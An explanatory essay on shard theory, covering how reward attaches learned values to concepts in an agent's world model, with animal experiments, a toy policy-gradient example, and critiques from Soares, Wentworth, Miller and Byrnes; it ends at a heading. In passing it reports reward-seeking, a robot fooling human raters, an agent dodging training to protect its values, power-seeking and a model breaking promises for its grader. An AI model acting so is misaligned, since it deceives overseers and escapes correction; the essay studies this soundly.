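# How learned values attach to concepts in an agent's world model: shard theory's claim and its critics

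## What it means for a learned value to be about something

Shard theory is an account of how a learner that receives rewards, whether a child or an artificial agent, comes to value things. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays begun that July for readers concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The theory's central claim is that reward training makes a learner care mainly about things as the learner itself represents them, such as juice or diamonds, and much less about reward or raw sensation. It uses "value" broadly, so a liking for juice counts as a value just as honesty does.

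Long before a baby who likes juice can ask for it, she has learned to predict that a tipped cup will spill, that there will be cold air and bottles behind the fridge door, and that a parent who leaves the room will usually come back. The part of an agent that makes such predictions, together with the concepts it uses to make them, is its *world model*. A *concept* is an internal representation of a kind of thing, such as "juice" or "cup". Shard theorists also call it an "abstraction".

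Much of this learning needs no reward. When the baby expects the cup to stay upright and it spills, the mismatch is enough to correct her expectation. Machine learning researchers call this *self-supervised learning*, in which the learner predicts one part of its data from another and adjusts when the prediction fails. Language models learn most of what they know about the world this way, by predicting the next word of a text. Animals can also learn without reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a classic experiment in which rats explored a maze that held no reward. When the experimenters later put a reward in the same maze, these rats learned to reach it faster than rats new to the maze.

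*Reward* is a separate signal. For an artificial agent, it is a number that the training process gives after some behaviour, which makes the computations behind that behaviour more or less likely in future. The baby's reward circuitry does a comparable job when the juice reaches her tongue. Just before the sip, she saw an orange blur, stretched out an arm and half listened to the radio. *Credit assignment* determines which of the computations involved are strengthened by the reward.

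A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that forms over many similar episodes and becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), uses friendship as its example. When a friend smiles, the person's reward centre activates, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Repeated episodes like this form a "friendship-shard", which draws the person toward the friend's company when the friend is nearby. According to the theory, human values consist of such influences.

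### Orange blur, reward or juice

Suppose the baby now reliably reaches for juice. The reaching by itself leaves open what her juice-shard responds to.

A baby's learned value for juice could respond to a sensory feature, so that she reaches whenever an orange patch fills the centre of her view. She would ignore juice behind her, lose interest if a parent dropped a cloth over the cup, and grab at an orange ball. A slightly cleverer baby might aim at the sensation and look for ways to get orange into view. She would turn round for the juice behind her, because she predicts that turning will bring up the orange patch, but a good photograph of juice would satisfy her just as much as a real glass of it.

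A learned value could be about reward itself. Suppose a baby goes for juice because she expects reward from it. In ordinary life she is hard to tell from a baby who cares about juice, since both will turn round, crawl and lift a cloth to get it. The difference appears when she can get reward without juice, or juice without reward. If a button beside the crib stimulated her reward circuit directly, and she understood what it did, she would prefer the button to the cup. If juice stopped setting off the circuit, she would leave it alone. Choosing actions because one expects reward for them, regardless of what anyone else wanted, is called *reward-seeking*.

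A baby's juice shard could instead respond to the concept of juice in her world model. She would then act on her beliefs about juice, turning round for the cup behind her or setting off for the kitchen if she believes the bottle is there. The photograph wouldn't attract her, and neither would the button, because she predicts that pressing it won't lead to juice. A shard's *attachment* to a concept is the link that makes the shard's influence depend on that concept. Some writers call this "binding" or "grounding".

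If the baby presses the button by accident, the stimulation is itself a reward, so credit assignment strengthens the pressing, and she may well press it again regardless of what she cared about before. Her choice is therefore informative about what she values only if she knows what the button does and has never pressed it.

A real agent's behavior may also depend on several things at once. An adult can like juice, like the pleasure of drinking it, and reach for any orange carton out of habit. Shard theorists allow that a trained agent may care about reward to some degree. Their claim is about what its behavior depends on most, which makes the claim harder to refute or confirm with a single case.

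### Changing what the animal believes

The imaginary babies differ in what kind of information affects their behavior, which gives a general test. If a value depends on a concept, a change in the agent's beliefs about the thing the concept refers to should change what the agent does, even when the scene in front of it looks the same.

Psychologists have run versions of this test on animals for decades. Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that perhaps the best sign that an animal has a goal is how readily the goal combines with new knowledge about the world. In their example, a rat has learned to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops heading for the old place after minimal training, researchers count that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps running there, it seems to be acting out of habit. The change has to be quick to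 count as evidence, because even a habit fades after enough visits without water.

Rats can quickly learn where rewards are hidden. In the 2026 study *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, five rats searched a round, 1.5-metre board for two hidden rewards whose locations the researchers changed every day. The rats' routes shortened mostly within the first ten or so of forty trials, and in a probe test afterwards they visited that day's locations.

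A mouse that learns quickly could still be following a sensory trail. For instance, it could mark its path with urine and sniff its way back to a water spout with no internal representation of where the spout is. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021) reports a test in which the entire maze was rotated 180 degrees, so that any scent gradient would lead to the wrong spot. The four mice still found the water. This rules out cues attached to the maze, though cues from the surrounding room could still have helped.

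Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts an older dispute over much the same issue. Edward Tolman held that rats learn a layout of their surroundings, while Clark Hull explained their behaviour by learned links from stimulus to response. In one maze design prompted by the dispute, a rat always starts from the north arm of a plus-shaped maze and always finds food in the west arm. It can succeed by going to a place or by turning right. The experimenter then starts it from the south. A rat that learned the turn ends up in the east arm, and a rat that learned the place turns left and goes west. Tolman's rats learned places faster than turns, but many later experiments challenged his conclusion. Goodman concludes that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training and the look of the room.

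Moving the food changes an animal's belief about where it is. Experimenters can also change how much the animal wants the food, or whether its action affects whether it gets the food. These changes test Dolan and Dayan's two criteria for goal-directed action, which are that the action must reflect knowledge of its consequences and that the animal must want those consequences at the moment of choice. To test the wanting, an experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, makes the food unpalatable, and then lets the animal press again without delivering any, so that no new experience of the food can retrain it. An animal whose pressing depends on the food presses less. To test the knowledge, the experimenter starts to give the food whether or not the animal presses. In *Controlling one's world* (2021), marmosets could perform two actions, each of which earned a different juice. When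 one juice began to arrive for free, they worked less for it than when they had to earn it.

Dolan and Dayan also describe a more revealing experiment, in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. The rats did not lack salt at the time. Later the experimenters deprived them of salt and let them press a lever that now gave nothing. The rats that had earned the sodium solution pressed more eagerly than those that had earned water. They must have learned what was in the liquid before they needed salt, and that knowledge guided their behaviour once they did.

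Long training can undo this sensitivity. Dolan and Dayan report that behaviour tends to start out goal-directed and become habitual with extensive practice, especially when a single action always yields a single outcome. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people who had trained briefly adjusted their behaviour when the outcome lost its value, but people who had trained extensively did not. So more reward can weaken the link between a behaviour and a concept.

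A failed test can also have more than one explanation. In Jean Piaget's A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy several times at place A and then, while the infant watches, at place B. Infants between 8 and 12 months often reach for A anyway. The review *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (2026) points out that success takes working memory, to keep track of the new location, and inhibition, to hold back a movement that worked before. A baby could therefore have a concept of the toy and want it but still reach for the wrong place.

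Passing the test doesn't show exactly what the rat values. Moving the water also moves the place where the rat can get reward, so a rat that cared only about reward would change course in the same way. So would a rat whose concept was "wet stuff" or "whatever ends thirst". The animal tests are good at showing that beliefs steer behaviour, but to learn which beliefs, an experimenter has to separate the candidates, as the imaginary button separates juice from reward.

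### The concept and the thing

Shard theorists often use diamonds instead of juice as their example of something an agent learns to value. One essay by Pope and colleagues is about training an agent to value diamonds, which are convenient because a diamond is far easier to define than a good life. But "it values diamonds" has two senses, and a good deal of argument comes from confusing them.

The claim that an agent values diamonds can mean that its decisions depend on its internal diamond concept, so that if it comes to believe the diamonds are in the next valley, it goes there. It can also mean that its decisions lead to actual diamonds, the carbon crystals. Neither guarantees the other. An agent whose concept includes cubic zirconia as well as diamond will respond to every change of belief as it should, but it will also collect fakes. An agent with an excellent concept may be mistaken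 about where the diamonds are. Conversely, an agent that collects whatever sparkles, in a mine where only diamonds sparkle, will collect real diamonds without having a diamond concept.

Abel and Ho propose that researchers separate the form of a goal (its syntax) from its meaning (its semantics), somewhat as linguists do with sentences. They take a goal's meaning to be a ranking of ways of behaving, rather than an object in the world such as a diamond. Still, their distinction helps explain how an agent with a flawed concept can do well for a long time. Two goals with different forms can yield roughly the same ranking, as when one person resolves to eat out less and another to cook at home more. Different world models can also lead to the same choices. A driver's mental map can leave out every bike path in town without making the route by car any worse, though the omission would matter if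 the driver switched to a bicycle. Similarly, a crude diamond concept is harmless as long as the differences it misses never affect the best choice.

A reward of "7" means nothing by itself. On Abel and Ho's account, it gets its meaning from the preferences over behaviour that it stands for. Similarly, the baby's reward circuit would produce the same signal after a sip whether the reward were "for" juice, sweet things, or the cup her father always uses. She may well have a concept of each, which leaves open which one her learned value will be about.

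Even if the value is about juice, her concept of juice will change. She will learn that juice is mostly water and sugar, that her grandmother counts tomato juice as juice, and that the carton marked "juice drink" contains hardly any. She will probably still be able to value juice as the concept changes. But an agent that revises its whole picture of the world may find that its old goal is no longer well defined in the new one. AI researchers call this an *ontological crisis*.

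## How shard theory says reward attaches behaviour to learned concepts

Pope and Turner argue that a learner builds most of its concepts by prediction, and that reward strengthens whatever computations were active just before it. Many of those computations already use the learner's concepts, so the resulting behaviour comes to depend on those concepts too. Pope and Turner developed this account for humans first, then applied it to artificial agents. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a view of AI alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

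### What genes can wire up

Shard theory's account of human values starts from three assumptions that Pope and Turner make about the brain. The first is that most of its circuits, especially in the cortex, begin with roughly random local connections and acquire their function through learning. The second is that the brain does self-supervised learning, which gives a baby her world model. The third is that it also does reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward. On this view, genes build some fairly crude circuits deep in the brain that produce reward in response to events such as sugar touching the tongue.

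Turner argues that genes could hardly build a reward circuit that responds to a learned concept. Engineers would face the same problem if they wanted to train an AI to value trees by rewarding it according to how many trees its world model contains. They couldn't write that rule in advance, because they wouldn't know where in the network the concept of a tree would form or what pattern of numbers would encode it. Similarly, a person's concept of death forms years after birth, in a cortex that began with random local connections, so no gene can specify which neurons will encode it.

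In an online discussion of human values, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist whose picture of the brain Pope and Turner drew on heavily, uses fear of death to illustrate the argument. To make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to connect, say, neurons 89642 and 976387 of the temporal lobe to circuits deep in the brain that produce fear. But different people probably represent death with different neurons, some cultures may have two concepts of death, and young children have none.

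Turner argues against the idea that a concept always ends up in roughly the same brain region, where an inborn circuit could look for it. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, which probably puts their concept of a person somewhere else, yet they still care about other people. Genes can connect inborn circuits to the senses, though, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye sit in predictable places. Turner therefore accepts that there could be an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers reward.

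Genes might also locate a concept indirectly. A circuit could store a few crude pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, connect to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. It could also store the face an infant sees most often and attach reward to that. Turner accepts that genes could do this with a face, but he doubts that it would pick out the concept "family". In 2022 he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent, and then at 3 per cent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a technique for steering what a network learns from particular data into a chosen part of the network. The technique suggests that a learning process can determine roughly where a concept forms, although it isn't clear that genes do anything similar.

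How much the human case can show about AI depends on this argument. If genes can't specify learned concepts, then people came to love their friends through crude reward and a learned world model, and similar ingredients might produce such values in a machine. If genes can, people had help that an AI in training would lack, and Turner has said he would then put less weight on his account of how values form.

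### From reflex to plan

In the juice story, the baby starts with little more than reflexes and waving arms. By chance she grabs a juice pouch and gets it to her mouth, and the sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens the computation that was active just before, roughly "when that shape is in front of me, grab it and drink". At this stage a sensory pattern drives the reaching, as it does for the baby who reaches for anything orange.

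Meanwhile her world model improves, and one day it represents juice within reach but behind her. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by reflex as before. The reward now strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. Nothing she could see when she turned looked like juice, so the reward ties the turn to her belief that the juice was behind her, which was active at the time. After enough such episodes, the belief alone makes her turn.

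In other episodes, the baby crawls to the kitchen when she believes the juice is there, or lifts a cloth when she believes the juice is under it. The sights and movements differ each time, but a belief about juice is active in all of them. Credit assignment therefore repeatedly strengthens the influence of the juice concept, but only occasionally strengthens that of any one sight or movement.

Later the baby learns to imagine a course of action and predict where it will lead. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans, meaning that the juice-shard makes a plan more likely if the world model predicts that it will end in juice. They don't think shards have plans of their own, and they estimate that most optimise about as much as a thermostat does. Because the juice-shard responds to predicted juice, the baby can adopt a plan she has never been rewarded for, such as holding out an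 empty cup to her grandmother.

Reward can shape the baby's values without her thinking about it. It changes the connections between computations that were already active, and she has no concept of her reward circuit for it to strengthen. By the time she learns as an adult that the circuit exists, she already values juice, friends and much else, and these values influence how she judges a plan to stimulate the circuit directly. Turner therefore expects any value that an agent places on reward itself to be secondary and weaker.

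The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever that stimulated certain areas of the brain until they were exhausted, ignoring food even when starving. The discovery began when Olds accidentally placed an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain. Each press itself brought reward, as with the button beside the crib, so the pressing doesn't show what the rats valued beforehand and isn't clear evidence against shard theory's account. The experiment also shows that a strong enough reward can build a new behaviour that overrides old ones, so further training could override a value that has attached itself to food or juice.

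The juice story also fits awkwardly with the animal experiments, because the baby progresses from reflex to concept, whereas the animals Dolan and Dayan describe tended to go from goal-directed action to habit. Shard theorists could point out that habits form most readily when a single action always leads to a single outcome, and a baby gets her juice in many ways. If that explains the difference, the story depends on the variety of her experience, and an artificial agent trained on a monotonous routine might well end up with habits.

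### Training an agent to value diamonds

Turner applied the idea to machines in October 2022 by imagining a training run that produces an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He says he made up a lot of the details and that many of them will turn out to be wrong. He offers the run as a template he expects to work for some sensible design choices. The agent can have other values, as long as diamonds are its strongest value.

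The run begins with self-supervised learning on images, text and other data in which diamonds appear more often than usual. The network then learns to control a robot body by imitating recordings of people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. So before the agent has received any reward, it can get around, and its world model contains a concept of diamonds.

*Policy gradient* training then changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) so that actions followed by reward become more probable. The agent already approaches diamonds some of the time, because it has learned to imitate people. When it does, it gets reward, and the update makes approaching more likely.

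Many different changes to the network would have that effect. Turner expects the update to favour simple links between what the network already represents and what it can already do, such as "if there is a diamond, move towards it". A rule that relied on a new concept would require the network to learn the concept first. He cites theoretical work according to which networks learn new behaviour faster when it resembles behaviour they have already learned.

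Simplicity alone doesn't favour diamonds, though, since "go to shiny things" and "go to gems" are simple links too. Each relies on a *proxy*, something that accompanied the intended target in training but can occur without it. Turner proposes replacing the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a small object that isn't a diamond, or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, and penalising the agent for approaching these. The diamond concept should then be one of the few active concepts in the network that distinguish rewarded approaches from penalised ones. Engineers could also check which of the network's features a diamond activates, and choose the scenes so that only the diamond feature gives the right answer every time.

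He also wants the diamond concept to be strongly active when the reward arrives, because he expects the update to draw more on strongly active features. He suggests, for example, putting a label reading "diamond" beneath the stone, so that both the sight and the word activate the concept.

All this happens early, before the agent can reason over long periods or knows that it is in training. A more sophisticated agent that cared about shiny things might deliberately avoid the penalised ones to keep training from changing its values. An early agent can't do that, so what it approaches shows what motivates it. Turner expects a few mistaken rewards to do little harm, but his critics worry more about them.

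### An example with two features

A very small agent makes the reasoning easier to check. It faces one object at a time and either approaches it or stays put. Two features describe the object: D, which is 1 for a diamond and 0 otherwise, and S, which measures shininess. The agent approaches with probability

p = sigmoid(wD·D + wS·S)

where wD and wS are its two weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming one half. Approaching earns a reward, and staying put earns nothing. Policy gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on expected reward, which for this agent is

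p(1 − p) · reward · feature

With both weights at zero, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the agent approaches a diamond with D = 1 and S = 1 and receives a reward of 1, both weights rise by 0.25, assuming a step size of 1. Training only on such diamonds raises the weights for "diamond" and "shiny" equally, so after this one step the agent would approach a shiny fake with probability 0.56.

A second scene has a shiny fake with D = 0 and S = 1, and approaching it earns a reward of −1. The fake leaves wD unchanged because its D is zero, but it lowers wS by 0.25. Together, the two scenes raise wD by 0.25 and leave wS unchanged. On the next step, the agent already approaches diamonds slightly more than half the time, so the diamond raises wS by slightly less than the fake lowers it, and wS drops just below zero. If training continues, the agent learns to avoid shiny things that aren't diamonds.

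Suppose next that shininess activates three times as strongly, so S = 3 for both the diamond and the fake. For each case, the table shows the total weight change across all scenes in the first step from zero weights.

| Scenes | S | Change in wD | Change in wS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 diamond | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 diamond, 1 penalised fake | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 diamond | 3 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 diamond, 1 penalised fake | 3 | +0.25 | 0 |
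| 4 diamonds, 1 penalised fake | 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 4 diamonds, 1 penalised fake | 3 | +1.00 | +2.25 |

When the agent sees only diamonds, the shininess feature S gains three times as much weight as the diamond feature D because it is three times as active. A feature's influence on the next decision is its weight times its activation, so S has nine times the influence of D, and the agent would now approach the shiny fake with probability 0.90. An equal number of fakes cancels the shininess weight's gain on the first step, however strong S is. But with one fake for every four diamonds, the shininess weight still gains more than twice as much as the diamond weight. The mistake is also slow to undo, because once the agent approaches nearly every shiny object, p(1 − p) is close to zero and each penalty barely changes the weights.

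The example supports Turner's expectation that strongly active features receive more of the update, and it shows why the label might help. With D = 3 and S = 1, a single diamond would add 0.75 to the diamond weight and only 0.25 to the shininess weight. But the result depends on which concept is more active, and a network could easily represent shininess more strongly than diamond.

A third feature, R, could stand for "approaching this will earn reward". If the agent doesn't know that it is in training, R is zero in every scene and its weight doesn't change. But if the agent already had this concept, R would be active for the diamond and inactive for the fake, so its weight would grow exactly as fast as D's. No choice of fakes could separate the two, because R is active whenever approaching earns reward. Turner's expectation that diamonds will matter more to the agent than reward therefore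 relies on the diamond concept forming and gaining influence before the reward concept does.

### Why a definition might be unnecessary

In Turner's story, an agent learns to value diamonds without anyone defining how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count. The more strongly an object activates the network's diamond concept, the more strongly the agent tends to approach it. A clear, cut diamond activates the concept fully and a doubtful specimen less so, which steers the agent towards typical diamonds. Turner argues that the same is true of people, some of whom come to value diamonds without precise rewards or a precise definition.

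Turner argues that an agent that values diamonds wouldn't seek out a carefully designed fake, even if the fake would activate its diamond concept more strongly than a real diamond does. The agent judges a plan by what it predicts will happen, and if it understands what the fake is, it will predict no diamonds. Similarly, someone who values time with friends wouldn't adopt a plan to trick themselves into believing they were with friends, because they can foresee that the plan involves no friends. Turner concedes that an agent might sometimes pick a plan because it overestimates how many diamonds the plan will bring. His argument also assumes that the network's concept resembles the human one, which is a separate claim.

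### Objections to the human premises

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with the psychology of learning. One of its objections is that reward need not attach behaviour to a concept, because it can condition a person to want something they have no concept of, and the conditioning need not create one. A child may reach for the juice box out of instinct. The essay describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The colours that had earned money later caught their attention automatically, and more so in people who released more dopamine, a chemical that the brain's reward pathways use. That learning does not seem to need any concept beyond the colour.

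Shard theorists can accept the result, because their account starts with a reflex to a sensory pattern. They have to show that beliefs gain more influence as experience becomes more varied. The experiments in which animals responded to changed beliefs support this for some behaviour, but not for behaviour that long practice has made habitual.

ErisApprentice also objects that the theory neglects top-down influences. A person on a diet sees juice, feels drawn to it, and then remembers the diet or realises that the carton belongs to a colleague. Lawrence Chan, who wrote a summary of shard theory, describes a similar case in which a "be healthy" shard steers someone away from a candy store before the candy shard activates. ErisApprentice replies that if such a shard always won, nobody would need to diet. However, shard theorists expect values to compete, so they don't need it to win every time.

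According to ErisApprentice, people also learn most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from others, by imitation and explanation. This fits the attachment claim, because shard theorists don't say that reward creates concepts. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an openly speculative essay inspired by Byrnes and shard theory, suggests that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn without reward, and that low-level reward signals help bind these concepts to behaviour.

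In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory treats the mind as a nearly blank slate and that behaviour genetics contradicts this. *Heritability* is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49 and typically a negligible effect of family environment. Personality traits, which he regards as partly made up of values, have a heritability of about 0.4. Heritability also often rises with age, and for intelligence it rises from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. Miller thinks shard theory implies that heritability should fall with age, as experience builds on the reward circuits that genes set up before birth.

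In the discussion, Byrnes said he would expect the rise, because people with similar inborn reward circuits tend to end up living similar lives, but only over time. A girl whose circuits would make her receptive to authoritarian ideas can't adopt them before she has heard any. Byrnes also pointed out that Pope and Turner call the cortex *locally* random, so its large-scale wiring can still be innate. Similarly, the designers of an image-recognition network decide which layers connect to which, but the weights start out random. An adult might like a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things, and Byrnes thinks nobody would posit a gene for each. He guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

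Pope replied that he roughly guesses genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He takes shard theory to concern how genes influence values, and says it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. This answers the objection from twin studies, because a gene that made sugar taste better and a gene that somehow wired desire to the concept of juice could produce the same similarity between twins. Miller himself notes that behaviour genetics doesn't explain how traits develop. But if Pope is right, the twin studies can't support shard theory either, because it would fit almost any moderate estimate of heritability.

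Miller also argues from evolution that animals reliably develop good responses to predators, mates and kin, whatever the obstacles in their genes. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. Turner agrees that evolution produces such responses but doubts that it does so by selecting on concepts. He imagines frogs that can learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent they cannot see. Selection might only be able to make them avoid something visible that tends to accompany it, and a biologist would see a well-adapted frog without noticing that it was not avoiding the undercurrent itself. This also makes Turner's own claim hard to test by watching animals.

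### Byrnes's learned critic

Byrnes accepts most of the same premises but describes the attachment differently. In *Two Subsystems* (2026), part of his introductory series on brain-like AI, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, and a Steering Subsystem centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in *Asterisk* magazine, likens the Learning Subsystem to a neural network that starts with random weights, while the Steering Subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies goals and reward signals. Byrnes writes in his summary of the series, *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from that inborn reward function.

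In shard theory, reward attaches to concepts through a learned *critic*, a part of the brain that estimates how good a thought is. Suppose someone tries an unfamiliar cake. The taste triggers reward, and the critic learns to give a higher value to the thought that was active at the time, which was about eating that cake. The next day the person thinks of walking to the bakery for another slice. This thought shares a concept with the earlier one, so the critic rates it highly, and the person goes. If the critic had given it a low rating, the idea would have been easy to drop. On this account, people primarily prefer thoughts, which may be about outcomes, actions or plans.

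In shard theory, reward strengthens the computations that produced the behaviour, and many shards then influence decisions, each in its own contexts. In Byrnes's account, reward trains the critic, and the critic's ratings determine which thoughts persist. The two accounts can agree about the baby and the juice, but the two-feature agent shows a weakness they share. A simple critic trained only on diamonds, with S = 3, stops learning once its predictions are right, and by then shininess accounts for nine-tenths of the reward it predicts.

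Some skeptics of shard theory argue that an agent with a good critic and the ability to reflect would work out what reward is and start to pursue it. Knowing what reward is isn't enough to make a plan to get it attractive, since the critic would first have to give a high value to the thought of reward. But the critic could easily learn to do so if the agent often thought about reward shortly before receiving it.

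Because the critic assigns value to thoughts, a trainer would ideally reward thoughts too. Byrnes suggests that programmers would eventually get an aligned AI if they could read its mind perfectly and gave reward whenever its innermost thoughts and plans were the ones they wanted. Parents can't train children this way because they have no direct access to a child's reward circuits or deepest thoughts. Similarly, a programmer who sees only that a robot has walked up to a diamond rewards whatever thought led it there.

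## The objection that training attaches behaviour to the wrong concept

Turner's training run relies on well-chosen scenes to attach the agent's behaviour to "diamond" rather than to something that merely accompanies diamonds. Two critics answered his essay, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, in detail. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote a short post against it. John Wentworth, who studies which concepts different minds would share, argued with Turner and Pope in the comments, though he thought most pieces of the story were basically right. Both critics mainly object that they expect the agent's values to be about the wrong things, not that reward can't give it values about the world.

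### Glitter, cut stones and thinking

Soares expects an agent that learns to approach diamonds to pick up many subgoals that are proxies for diamonds, such as glittering things, stones cut in a stylised way, and being near a diamond, as opposed to diamonds existing. He thinks a powerful agent could probably best satisfy all of them together by filling the universe with something that isn't diamond, and that the problem would appear once the agent began to reflect on its own motives.

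Turner asked why these goals would form instead of a diamond value rather than alongside it. The agent in his story also ends up caring somewhat about power, games, human approval and reward. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways he expects the story to go wrong. But he considers it a research problem that fairly simple interventions could plausibly solve.

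The two also had different standards of success. MIRI researchers posed the diamond problem as a challenge to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing. Turner thinks that goal is a mistake and wants only an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, whatever else it does. An agent that strongly values diamonds but also likes glitter would fail MIRI's test and could pass Turner's.

However, an agent would fail both tests if each of its values were for something close to diamonds but not diamonds. Wentworth pointed out that proxies tend to fail together, because the conditions that separate one from diamonds often separate the others too. If all the agent's shards are imperfect proxies, there are probably actions that satisfy all of them without producing diamonds. So Turner's reply to Soares works only if at least one strong shard is about diamonds themselves.

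Soares also argues that an agent trained only around diamonds never learns to think much and becomes an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but the rewards for those tasks would also promote goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently.

Turner's run includes harder tasks, from simulated chess to real-world mazes, and the agent finds a diamond and receives its reward at the end of each one. He expects the diamond shard to gain the most overall, since diamonds are present at every reward and maze-solving at only some of them. The juice story uses the same argument, with beliefs about juice as the common element across many episodes. This is a good reason to expect the diamond shard to gain more than a narrow skill like solving mazes. It is a weaker reason to expect it to gain more than a goal like understanding the world,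 which would help with nearly every task and so would also be active at nearly every reward. Turner accepts that the agent would come to seek power for this reason.

Something similar may happen in language models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the term "hitchhiker traits" for traits that training selects for even though the reward doesn't explicitly target them. Such traits support Soares's claim that extra tendencies come along with the intended ones. Turner's case depends on a separate question, which is how strong those tendencies would be compared with the intended value.

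### When the labeller makes mistakes

Wentworth thought the story had one fatal flaw, its assumption that the people giving the rewards would always get them right. People make mistakes, and they tend to repeat the same kinds. Suppose the agent has a concept of the process that decides its rewards. That concept matches the reward even where the labeller is wrong, while "diamond" does not. Only random noise would make "diamond" match the reward where the labelling concept does not. Reward would therefore strengthen the labelling concept more than the diamond concept.

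Pope replied that neural networks, including brains, are very bad at inferring a distant cause from its effects. People learn about their reward circuitry from neuroscience books, not by noticing when they feel rewarded, and even neuroscientists don't usually organise their lives around activating it. Pope added that networks readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule and don't need to find the deeper rule that explains them.

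Wentworth partly accepted this and weakened his premise. He said the agent needn't understand the whole labelling process, because any simple pattern in the errors would be enough. He recalled an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot on video, and the robot learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it, which it could learn without needing to understand its judges.

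In his main reply, Turner imagines people watching and labelling as the agent approaches objects between 50 and 1,000 times at the very start of reward training. At that point the agent already has a diamond concept but has never encountered this labelling, so he sees no reason for the update to build a new concept of the labeller. Concepts of the training process do matter later, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a late version of OpenAI's o3 broke promises far more often when it believed its grader rewarded task completion.

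Wentworth answered that the agent needs more than a concept of diamond. "Approach a diamond" combines that concept with concepts of approaching and of the body that approaches, so the agent must assemble something like a short sentence in its internal language. A sentence describing a pattern in the labeller's errors might be just as short. Turner said he had already assumed this, since reward only has to connect "diamond" to a skill the agent has.

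### A hundred labelled stones

The two-feature agent now sees 50 diamonds and 50 pieces of shiny glass. The labeller gives +1 for every approach to a diamond and is supposed to give −1 for every approach to glass, but mistakes ten of the glass pieces for diamonds and rewards those too. As before, all weights start at zero, so each scene changes the weight of every active concept by 0.25 times the reward. The table shows how many objects of each kind activate each concept and the total change in each concept's weight on the first step.

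| Concept | Diamonds (+1) | Convincing glass (+1) | Obvious glass (−1) | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 50 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| What the labeller rewards | 50 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Shiny | 50 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Convincing fake | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

If the agent already has a concept of what the labeller rewards, that concept gains more weight than "diamond" does, as Wentworth predicts. If the agent doesn't have the concept yet, the concept's weight stays at zero, like that of the reward feature R in the earlier example, and Turner's point about timing holds.

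If the agent has only the concepts "diamond" and "shiny", the ten mistakes do fairly little harm. The agent can't tell the convincing glass from the rest, so each wrong reward cancels one right penalty. Glass as a whole still earns a net penalty, 30 instead of 50, and with enough training the agent learns to avoid all of it. More mistakes would gradually slow this learning, until the labeller rewards more than half the glass and the agent learns to approach it. Turner describes a similar relationship, in which the strength of the intended value falls smoothly as mistakes increase, with a few sudden drops at the low end.

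The result changes if the agent has a concept that picks out the ten mistakes. The weight on "convincing fake" rises by only 2.5 on the first step, but no penalty ever lowers it, so it keeps rising until the agent approaches convincing fakes almost every time. With fewer mistakes, this would take longer but still happen. The diamond weight grows too, so the agent ends up valuing both diamonds and fakes, much as Turner suggested to Soares.

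Wentworth gave an example of a concept that could cause this problem even if the agent knew nothing about its training. An agent might well have one concept for both real diamonds and fakes that fool most people, because the two behave alike in much of the world and jewellers use both. In the table, this concept would be active for exactly the same objects as "what the labeller rewards", and would also gain 15. Turner's point about timing doesn't rule this out, because the agent could have learned the concept in earlier training.

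Turner replied that many later rewards would involve diamonds but not their appearance, for instance in text games where the agent goes on quests for them. Another 100 such rewards at the same rate would add 25 to the diamond weight and nothing to the lookalike concept. The agent would then prefer diamonds to fakes by a wide margin, but would still be drawn to a fake when no diamond was around.

### Missed rewards and false ones

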